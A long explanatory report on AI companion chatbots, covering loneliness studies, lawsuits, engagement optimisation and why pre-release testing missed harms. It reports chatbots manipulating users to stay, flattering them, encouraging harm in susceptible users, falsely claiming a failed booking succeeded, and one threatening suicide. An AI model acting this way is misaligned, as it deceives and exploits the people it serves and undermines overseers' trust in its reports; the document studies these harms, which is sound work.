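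The trials suggest that a typical adult who uses a companion for a few minutes a day gets a small, temporary benefit, with little change in loneliness after a few weeks. They give no reason to expect such a person to become seriously dependent or to prescribe a companion as a treatment for loneliness.

### What the benefits are worth

Temporary relief still has value, and a companion is available at three in the morning and costs far less than a therapist. UBC's researchers point out that the students in their study had many chances to meet people, and that elderly or more isolated users might gain more. Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

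Some users describe benefits that a loneliness scale would not measure. One member of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI has borderline personality disorder, a condition that can make emotions and relationships very unstable, and constantly looks for signs of rejection when talking to people. The member finds talking to a chatbot restful and reports having more energy for human friends as a result. Another says a companion helped them cut down on heavy drinking. These users may be mistaken about the cause, but both describe a companion that helped with the rest of their lives rather than displacing it.

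In an experiment, Dunn and two colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. They then had half of them prepare for it with a chatbot and the other half use the chatbot for something unrelated. Those who had practised were more likely to have the conversation. A chatbot may therefore help a lonely person more as a way to rehearse conversations than as a substitute for company.

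The most serious claimed benefit is preventing suicide. In late 2021, researchers surveyed about 1,000 students who used Replika. The best-known result, cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), is that 3% of them, or about 30 people, said the app had helped to prevent their suicide. The app would have been valuable if it saved even one of them.

But the survey can't show how many students Replika saved. It couldn't include anyone who had died despite using the app, and it had no comparison group that could show what similar students would have done without it. The students had also chosen to use Replika. De Freitas and colleagues, who also studied the app, think such early surveys can't test its effects because people who choose a companion differ from those who don't. The version those students used also relied on a much older language model, so the result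 is weak evidence about today's products.

It should also be read alongside the chat logs from people who reported harm, in which chatbots sometimes encouraged users who expressed thoughts of suicide. A companion might help one person through a crisis and make another's worse. The average effect across all users could then be close to zero even though some were helped and others harmed.

### When a company changes the companion

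Users of a companion chatbot depend on a company that can change it overnight. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because of risks to children and emotionally fragile people. Around the same time, Luka removed the app's erotic role-play for users everywhere. De Freitas and colleagues cite an estimate that around half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with it. Many found that a chatbot that had been affectionate the day before now changed the subject or turned them down. Some were so distressed that moderators of a Replika forum posted details of suicide prevention services. In March, Luka restored the old behaviour for people who had joined before February.

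Something similar happened on a larger scale in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After protests, it returned GPT-4o to paying subscribers within days. About a sixth of the posts that Pataranutaporn and colleagues analysed were about coping with such changes. One member wrote, "I am grieving because they are nothing like themselves on GPT-5." Another had applied for a 13-hour work shift to pay for the subscription that would bring a companion back. Others kept logs of important conversations and wrote detailed instructions, hoping to recreate the personality on a new model.

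OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT has so many users that this could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and those who kept choosing GPT-4o over a newer model were probably among the most attached to it.

This grief shows that the attachments were strong, but not that they were harmful. People also grieve for pets, and we don't conclude that they should not have had them. Unlike pet owners, though, chatbot users rent their companions from a company that can change the companions' character.

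Companies also have a good reason to replace such models. GPT-4o had done much worse than GPT-5 in tests with simulated delusions on ChatGPT's website. Users loved GPT-4o partly for its warmth and approval, and the same qualities made it more likely to encourage a false belief. OpenAI probably could not have removed the risk without changing the personality. Keeping the model available would have spared attached users a loss but left them, and others, exposed to its faults.

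Pataranutaporn and colleagues want developers to take some responsibility for continuity. A company could at least announce a change well in advance and let users save their conversations. It could also survey users before and after withdrawing a companion, which would provide evidence that no short trial can. Users should see more of other people afterward if the companion had been displacing friends, but would become lonelier if it had been making up for a lack of company.

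### Children and teenagers

None of the trials in the table recruited schoolchildren, so their mostly reassuring results should not be applied to that group. Teenagers are still learning how to deal with rejection and disagreement, which a companion rarely offers. Some also use companions in place of professional help. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used companions for emotional or mental health support.

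The best-known legal case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the app was dangerously designed and marketed to children without adequate warnings, and that its chatbots had drawn her son into romantic and sexual conversations that he came to depend on.

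The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what the chatbots wrote. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. Other families could now expect courts to consider whether a chatbot was a defective product, as they might with a car or a toy.

In January 2026, before the case reached trial, Garcia, Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. The companies also settled with families in other states, and the terms were not published. So no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to Sewell's death. The settlement is not evidence either way, since a company may settle even a weak case against it to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

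By then, Character.AI had changed its product. After the lawsuit it introduced a separate model for teenagers and reminders about time spent on the app. In October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then it limited them to two hours of chat a day, a cap it planned to lower in stages. They could still use the app to make videos and stories with its characters.

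The rule also took companions away from teenagers who were attached to them, though with a few weeks' notice, which was more than Replika's users had received. It works only if the company can tell how old its users are, and it covers only one app. A 16-year-old who has lost a companion on Character.AI can ask a general assistant to play the same part, and adults on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI have already shown that this is easy.

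## Do chatbots capture attention?

In the trials of companion chatbots, researchers decided how long people talked, but ordinary users decide for themselves, and companies may try to influence them. Long use, use that a person regrets and design meant to prolong use are easy to confuse. A novelist may spend six hours a day working through a plot with ChatGPT without regret, while someone who spends 20 minutes every night asking it whether an ex still cares may wish they hadn't. A feature that a company builds to keep people talking may also fail to do so.

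Usage logs show how long people talk to chatbots, but researchers have to ask users whether they wish they had stopped sooner. Outsiders need company documents to learn what a feature is meant to do. Without them, an experiment can still show what the feature does. Few studies have measured more than one of these things.

### Training for longer conversations

The most detailed account from a company comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, set out to make people talk for longer and come back more often. Their models are now obsolete, but the method is simple:

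1. They took a language model and trained it further on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland.
2. They labelled millions of past replies. A reply counted as engaging if the user then sent at least one more message (two, in later versions).
3. They trained a second, smaller model to predict this label from the recent conversation.
4. For each new reply, the chatbot wrote four candidates, and the app showed the user the one that the second model scored highest.

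Suppose a user writes that it is getting late, and the chatbot could either say good night or ask what the user was going to say about their sister. The second model will probably favour the question, because it has learned which kind of reply usually gets an answer. This can happen without anyone at the company writing a rule to keep users talking. The labels also count a reply as a failure if the user left because they were satisfied.

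Chai tested the filter by giving it to a random subset of users. After training on 12 million examples, the filter made conversations 51% longer. The paper's abstract reports gains of up to 70%, but the largest gain in the reported experiments is 54%, and part of that came from a better underlying chatbot. Chai then compared three versions of the filter in a month-long test. One favoured replies that would keep the user talking, one favoured replies that the user would not ask the app to replace, and one combined the two aims.

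| What the filter favoured | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These gains are relative, so if 10% of users would have come back on day 30 without the filter, the combined filter would have raised that to about 13%. The filter that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back, so a company that wants users to return has reason not to aim for length alone.

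In Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, a company rewards its chatbot for long conversations in 2024, then notices that the chatbot is stalling and corrects it. The chatbot company Chai did something similar in 2023 and reported the longer conversations as a success. Irvine and colleagues, who wrote the report, assumed that people who keep talking are enjoying themselves and did not ask users whether they were glad of the extra time.

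### Training on users' approval

A company can also train a chatbot on its users' ratings. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what might happen. The researchers started with a small model that already behaved safely and trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training. In another setting, a ticket-booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, since users could not see the error.

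Most real people would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users rewarding such encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. The chatbot learned to encourage harm in that 2% and give everyone else proper advice, because this earned the most approval from both groups. Even if such a chatbot gave every susceptible user a harmful reply, its overall failure rate would be only 2%. The trained chatbot also scored the same as the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

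Adding safety examples to the training data did little to help. Removing conversations that another model flagged as harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of the trip.

The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and no real users took part. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same period in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing real evaluators of wrong answers. Later evidence from commercial chatbots is mixed. OpenAI said that its flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy. This fits the general prediction, although the model flattered users widely rather than targeting a few. At Anthropic, as described earlier, users' ratings favoured conversations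 that seemed to have misled them, but one of the company's scoring models hardly favoured these conversations. User ratings can therefore reward manipulation, but how much remains in the finished product depends on what else the developer rewards. None of this later work shows a commercial chatbot singling out susceptible users.

### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion chatbot instead of just closing the app, so the company's software can detect that they are about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps responded. They had GPT-4o play the user for four exchanges, sent a goodbye, and recorded the reply. Two researchers read 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to make the user stay, such as guilt, hints of something interesting still to come,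 or a character grabbing the user's arm.

Such attempts appeared in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai, an average of 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced none, so a companion app can operate without them.

A language model wrote the users' side of these conversations, although the paper's abstract calls the goodbyes "real farewells". In separate records from three other chatbots or earlier versions, about 12% to 23% of real conversations contained a goodbye. If the five apps responded to real goodbyes in the same way, users would get one of these replies in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

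To test whether the replies keep people chatting, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a normal farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and people could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

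| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains that it got no answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Asks if the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
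| Says it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

De Freitas and colleagues summarise the result as an increase of up to 14 times, but that is for the number of messages, from an average of about a quarter of a message. The best hook kept people chatting about six times as long, or 82 seconds longer. It worked equally well after 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, so it did not depend on a long relationship.

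The promise of one more thing kept people chatting out of curiosity, while pushier replies made some of them angry enough to answer back. Others stayed to be polite. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three quarters of the 250 conversations examined in which people had replied to a manipulative message, the person said again that they were leaving. This is good evidence that a chatbot can delay people who want to go. But a delay of a minute or two in a paid study is much smaller than a lost evening, and nobody followed these people to see whether the delays added up.

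The experiments also can't show that the companies intended this behavior. On several apps, users create the characters, and a language model could have learned to plead from fiction in which lovers beg each other to stay. The text on an account-deletion page is better evidence of intent, since it is a fixed message that the company chose to display. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that Character.AI warned users who were deleting their accounts that they would lose "the love we shared" and "the memories we have together".

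### People who find it hard to leave

Two 2026 preprints describe people whose relationships had lasted much longer than 15 minutes. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with chatbots as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. Ten of the relationships were ongoing. The researchers did not specifically recruit people who were struggling to leave.

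Many of the chatbots ended their messages with a question, so conversations had no natural end. Some also asked for care. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she meant it. Another had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. A third participant was with her boyfriend in another city when her chatbot sent phone notifications asking why she wasn't with it instead.

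In the most serious case, a chatbot threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship. The threat frightened her even though she knew the chatbot was not a person, and it discouraged her from trying another. A different user had created the character, basing it on a mentally ill man in a book. The threat may therefore have come from the role rather than from any plan to keep customers, although the company still allowed it.

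Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning design that uses people's wish to maintain a relationship to benefit the product. They describe the chatbots' messages well, but they infer the purpose of those messages from the companies' need for profit. The participants used at least a dozen products, including ChatGPT and Claude, and the same clinging message could come from a company's instructions, from training, or from a role the user had asked the chatbot to play.

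The other preprint, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, did look for people who had trouble leaving their AI companions. IBTimes UK's *AI Breakups Are Leaving People Totally Shattered* reports that the team analysed 2,782 Reddit posts and interviewed 16 such people. The researchers use the term "addictive intimacy" to mean that the qualities that make these relationships rewarding also make them hard to give up. If they are right, removing guilt trips at the end of a conversation would help only partly, because users would still find an attentive, affectionate companion hard to leave.

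The same article describes a woman in her twenties who sometimes spent six to eight hours a day with characters on Character.AI. She hid this from her boyfriend until he found the conversations, and she believes it contributed to their break-up. Her story doesn't show how much of that time was due to the app's design.

### What heavy use goes with

The largest studies of heavy use came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025. One was the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which people exchanged over 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. The researchers assigned each person a kind of chatbot and conversation, but let people choose how much to use it beyond a few minutes a day. People who used it more tended to finish the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, to socialise less with other people, and to score higher on a scale of problematic use.

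As in the year-long survey of loneliness, the extra use may not have caused the harm, because people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to the chatbot more. Results from the problematic-use scale are also hard to interpret, because people who use a chatbot a lot are more likely to say that they use it too much. Participants averaged only about five minutes a day, so the trial provides little information about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

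Such people appear in the companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which used software to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, so results for the average user may be a poor guide to the people most involved. However, a few enthusiasts account for much of almost any activity, from running to chess, so concentrated use is not in itself a sign of harm. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which had an interest in the result but was also the only organisation that could have supplied the data.

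The Stanford study of companions, a study of more than 1,000 Character.AI users, found that heavy use was associated with low well-being among people who had few friends or relatives to confide in. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that just under 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, yet half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or partner. Many of them may have started using the app for entertainment and become attached later. Researchers could test whether the app lowers well-being by paying a random half of a group of heavy users to stop for a month.

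### Is it an addiction?

Researchers at the University of British Columbia think that some chatbot users are addicted. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon*, they took 334 Reddit posts by people who called themselves addicted to chatbots, or feared that they were, and compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use for behavioural addictions such as gambling. In such an addiction, the activity dominates the person's life, regulates their mood, and takes more and more time to have the same effect. Stopping causes distress, the habit damages work or relationships, and attempts to quit end in relapse.

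The posts described three kinds of habit: role-play in fantasy worlds, emotional attachment to a companion, and endless rounds of questions and answers. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that different habits need different remedies. Building relationships with people helped in all four cases of attachment where someone had tried it, but in none of the three cases of role-play. Writing, drawing, gaming and similar hobbies helped in 18 of 19 cases. The samples are tiny, and people who found a remedy may be more likely to post about it. Still, the difference in how well relationships worked makes sense if role-players mainly want a story and people attached to a companion want company.

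Teenagers report similar problems. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes over 300 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds who said they relied too much on Character.AI. Some had lost sleep or fallen behind at school. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), a larger study by the same group, covered 3,930 posts and also found teenagers who used companions for comfort, to explore their identity or to rehearse relationships. They could still feel guilt or grief even though they knew the chatbot was artificial.

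Researchers can't estimate how common addiction is from posts they chose because the writers complained of it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found no mention of harm in 71% of posts on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, but users celebrate their companions there, so those posts are just as unrepresentative in the other direction.

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. The reviewers accept that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but found that the studies do not establish either true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. They think involvement falls along a wide spectrum.

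Much of the disagreement is about what the six signs prove. Someone newly in love also thinks about one person all day, feels better after talking to them, wants more of their time and is miserable when they are away. Distress at losing a chatbot may therefore be withdrawal or grief. Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues* (2026) describes an analysis of 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates that changed people's companions. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on Replika's forums and from 20% to 33% on ChatGPT's. Julian De Freitas, who led the work, treats this as a reaction to loss and says attachment to an AI is "not problematic per se".

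Damage to a person's life and repeated failure to stop are better signs of addiction, because a happy relationship involves neither. Some of the posts describe both. But to show that chatbot addiction is a separate disorder, researchers would also need to rule out conditions that doctors already recognise. The boy who kept asking ChatGPT whether he would pass chemistry might have an anxiety problem that would show up in another way if he lost his phone. The review is right that nobody has done this work, but that gap in the evidence is no reason to tell someone who has tried five times to delete an app that nothing is wrong.

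### Who gains from longer conversations?

A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra when a subscriber sends twice as many messages, and it must pay for the extra computing. Chai's researchers found that letting their filter choose from more candidate replies made conversations even longer, but they kept to four partly because of the cost. A subscription business needs people to renew, so it benefits more from a habit than from long sessions. Free users are a partial exception, since those who reach a usage limit may decide to pay.

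In August 2025, OpenAI said that it did not measure ChatGPT's success by time spent or clicks, and cared more about whether people had done what they came to do. It added that it did pay attention to whether they came back daily, weekly or monthly. That November, the New York Times reported on an internal memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The memo does not contradict the public statement, but a target for daily users can reward undesirable behavior, such as flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people were more inclined to return to a chatbot that had flattered them.

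Advertising gives a company a more direct reason to prolong conversations, because each extra message is another chance to show an ad. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, it repeated that it did not optimise for time spent. Anthropic said the next month that Claude would stay free of ads, arguing that ads would create an incentive to maximise use when the most helpful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so this argument also makes its own business model look good. Outsiders can't check either company's promise without seeing what the company rewards in training and which measures it uses to decide whether to release an update.

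Companion apps have the strongest incentive to capture attention because they sell the relationship itself, and many combine subscriptions with ads and paid extras. But an app's source of revenue does not reliably predict its behavior. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested them. PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates of manipulative replies to users' goodbyes, while Chai, which had openly trained its chatbots to keep people talking, had the lowest rate of the five commercial apps.

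Competition might discourage the crudest tactics, because people who read a needy or threatening reply were much more inclined to quit the app. It is unlikely to discourage the promise of "one more thing", which kept people in the conversation longest and made them no more inclined to quit the app than an ordinary farewell did.

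## Why did testing before release miss these harms, and what detects them now?

Chai deliberately trained its chatbots to prolong conversations. OpenAI says it made ChatGPT more flattering by mistake in April 2025, and that its checks before release didn't stop this. It published two accounts of the episode within days. OpenAI has a stake in how the episode is judged, but its accounts are unusually detailed, and it admits errors it could have kept quiet about.

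### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates a model that people are already using. The scores used in training come from several reward signals, which may separately measure whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

The result depends on how much weight each signal carries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it counts for only 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8, even though the main signal itself works as before.

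The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data, changes to how the model used memory, and the new reward based on users' ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

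Before the release, OpenAI ran four kinds of check.

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Fixed sets of problems in mathematics, coding and chat, plus personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly whether malicious users could get harmful help; also replies about suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some thought it slightly off |
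| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | Users liked it |

None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, though OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. The expert testers did not name it either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI also had researchers working on emotional reliance, which the GPT-4o system card had warned about, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company gave favourable metrics more weight than a few people's unease, and later called this "the wrong call".

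OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Withdrawing the update only partly fixed the problem, because the update had exaggerated a fault that GPT-4o already had, and OpenAI restored a version with a milder form of that fault. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents later sued OpenAI, died on 11 April, before the update. Allan Brooks's three weeks of delusion came in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

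OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, to block a release over behaviour problems even when its metrics were good, and to announce small updates as well as large ones. In October 2025, it said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests.

### Why good results were misleading

The flattery itself was easy to detect. Users noticed it within days in ordinary conversations, and a few dozen test questions containing mistaken or grandiose claims would probably have revealed it. OpenAI missed it because it did not require such a test before release, a fairly simple mistake to correct.

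Delusional spirals are much harder to detect, because most safety tests at the time gave the model a single question and scored its answer. If a user asks whether a pattern in prime numbers might be important, "that's an interesting idea" is a harmless reply the first time, but it is a worse reply the fortieth time, when the user has stopped sleeping. A single-question test scores both replies the same way. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training could weaken as a conversation grew.

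The trial with real users had a different weakness. It measured whether people liked the new version, and people tend to like flattery. Someone in the first week of a delusional spiral is probably enthusiastic, writes many messages and comes back every day, so OpenAI would have counted that person as a satisfied customer. A larger trial would have had the same flaw and made the company more confident in the wrong conclusion.

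In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI admits that it paid too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It proposed giving more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with users who later regret the time they spent, but not with someone who remains delighted with a false discovery.

The safety tests also missed these harms because they mainly simulated malicious users seeking help to harm others. In the 2025 cases, the person in danger was usually the user, who had asked for nothing forbidden.

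### How many users would a trial need?

Even a trial that looked for the right harm could miss it if the harm were rare. If the harm affects a fraction *p* of users each year, the chance that *n* users all go a year unharmed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When that chance is 5% or less, a trial that finds no cases excludes the rate *p* with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To exclude a rate of 1 user in 10,000 a year, a trial would have to follow about 30,000 users for a year and find no cases.

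| Yearly rate to exclude | User-years without a case | Users needed in a four-week trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,900 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 39,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 390,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3.9 million |

Expert testers fall far short of these numbers. A hundred people using a new model for a month provide about eight user-years. If they all stay well, the company can rule out only a harm that affects more than about a third of users a year.

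A company as large as OpenAI could reach the required numbers in a public trial. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so giving a new version to 1% of them for three days would provide about 41,000 user-years. But the rule of three works only if the risk is the same on the first day as in the third month. A delusion that takes three weeks to develop will not appear in a three-day trial, however many people take part. The rule also requires somebody to notice every case. If the company notices one in ten, it needs ten times as many users.

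Psychosis caused by a chatbot is harder still to detect because some users would develop psychosis anyway. A trial with 30,000 user-years would include about eight first episodes even if the chatbot were harmless, so the company would have to compare people using the old and new versions. To have an 80% chance of detecting one extra case per 10,000 people, it would need roughly 500,000 people in each group for a year. A developer that releases several updates a year can't run a trial that large for each one, so some rare harms will become visible only after release.

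### What the safety frameworks left out

Large AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangers they check for before releasing a powerful model. OpenAI's first, "beta" version tracked four categories of risk: cyberattacks, persuasion, models acting autonomously, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The company replaced it on 15 April 2025, ten days before the flattering update reached all users. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It no longer tracks persuasion, which OpenAI said it would handle through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

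Keeping the persuasion category would probably not have stopped the April update, although the timing of its removal looks bad and Fortune (2025) reported that some critics objected. OpenAI was still tracking persuasion when it released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it rated the model a medium risk, which was low enough for release. Its tests compared how far the model and human writers could shift people's political opinions. Barnes had described that danger in 2021, a persuader with a message to promote. Such tests won't detect the effect of a sycophantic chatbot, which makes people surer of what they already suspect.

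The rules for choosing which dangers to track matter more. Under the 2025 framework, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (impossible at that scale or cost without advanced AI), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Psychosis-like episodes might meet the severity criterion if the cases are added together. If Scott Alexander's strict estimate of 1 case in 100,000 people a year applied to ChatGPT's billion monthly users, and chatbots caused every case, about 10,000 people a year would become psychotic because of a chatbot. But people had delusions long before AI, and these episodes develop over weeks and often respond to treatment. The criteria suit a pandemic or a cyberattack, where it would be too late to act after the first cases. They exclude harm that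 is slow, treatable and thinly spread, even if the total is large.

The framework also covers incremental updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability. The April update changed the model's personality, so it probably would not have received this review even if OpenAI had been tracking delusions.

OpenAI says, reasonably, that other parts of its safety work deal with less severe risks, and a team that must prevent a pandemic shouldn't spend its time on flattery. That division of labour works only if somebody gives the lesser risks proper attention, but OpenAI admitted in its account of the April update that its reviews of general model behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its reviews of tracked risks.

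Academic researchers neglected these harms too. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for terms related to different kinds of harm. In 2025, those conferences published about 18,000 papers, more than 2,000 of them on AI safety. Ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health, and only two papers in the whole period studied dealt with addiction. Misinformation, factual errors, discrimination and hate speech received the most attention. Documents that seven developers published about their models from 2022 to 2025 followed a similar pattern.

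A keyword search can miss relevant work. A paper on sycophancy may not mention mental health in its abstract, and psychiatrists and researchers on human-computer interaction mostly publish elsewhere. Even if the true number of relevant papers were ten times higher, they would still make up less than 5% of the safety papers.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the neglect, though they say the list rests heavily on their own perception. Companies work first on what the law requires and on what makes customers trust the product. Researchers prefer harms they can identify in a single piece of text, and problems on which they expect quick progress. University researchers also tend to follow the industry's agenda. The preference for harms visible in a single text fits the failure of the tests especially well. Anyone can label a racial slur in one sentence, but recognising growing dependence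 requires following a person across many conversations.

### What companies see after release

After release, a company can search conversations for harm. Its software can scan far more of them than any doctor or journalist could read, and the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death suggests that such software may record a lot.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after their son Adam died by suicide. Their main allegations, according to their lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), are that GPT-4o made Adam psychologically dependent, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The Raines say the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, and that OpenAI never intervened.

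In its reply, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that he broke its terms of use by getting around the safeguards, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Neither side's claims are court findings.

Both sides' numbers could be right. A system that judges each message separately might flag hundreds of messages and offer help a hundred times without responding to the trend. If the alleged figures are correct, the clearest warning was the roughly tenfold rise over four months, and the software that scores messages would have had the same weakness as a test made of single questions.

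Someone must also decide how to respond to a warning. OpenAI's published rate implies that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes on each would require about 5,000 full-time trained reviewers, which would be expensive but possible for one of the world's largest technology companies. The reviewers would still have few good options, since they might not know where a user lives, and an unexpected police visit can put a person in crisis at greater risk. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it might refer threats against other people to the police but was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy.

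A mass shooting at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 led to a dispute over that policy on threats to others. Michigan Public (2026) reports that victims' families filed seven lawsuits, alleging that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for planning gun violence and failed to tell the authorities. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and Sam Altman apologised publicly. Later suits claim that executives responsible for public relations overrode the safety team's advice to report the account. The company disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

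*OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the court in November that it should not have the same duty to warn as a psychotherapist. A therapist knows a few dozen patients well, while OpenAI has never met its users. But the families allege that OpenAI's staff had noticed the threat, identified the account and discussed it.

Closer monitoring also intrudes on people who need no help. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that outside contractors read millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If people think a stranger may read what they write, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. That might protect a few of them, but monitoring would then miss people it is meant to find.

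### What outsiders can see

People outside the companies have three main ways to detect harm without going to court. Researchers can run multi-turn tests, and those on delusions have shown large differences between models. Of the three methods, only these tests can catch a fault before release. A test for delusions written in 2024 would probably have caught the problem in GPT-4o. But the tests cover only dangers their designers have thought of, and because they use simulated users, they can't show whether a real person would become ill.

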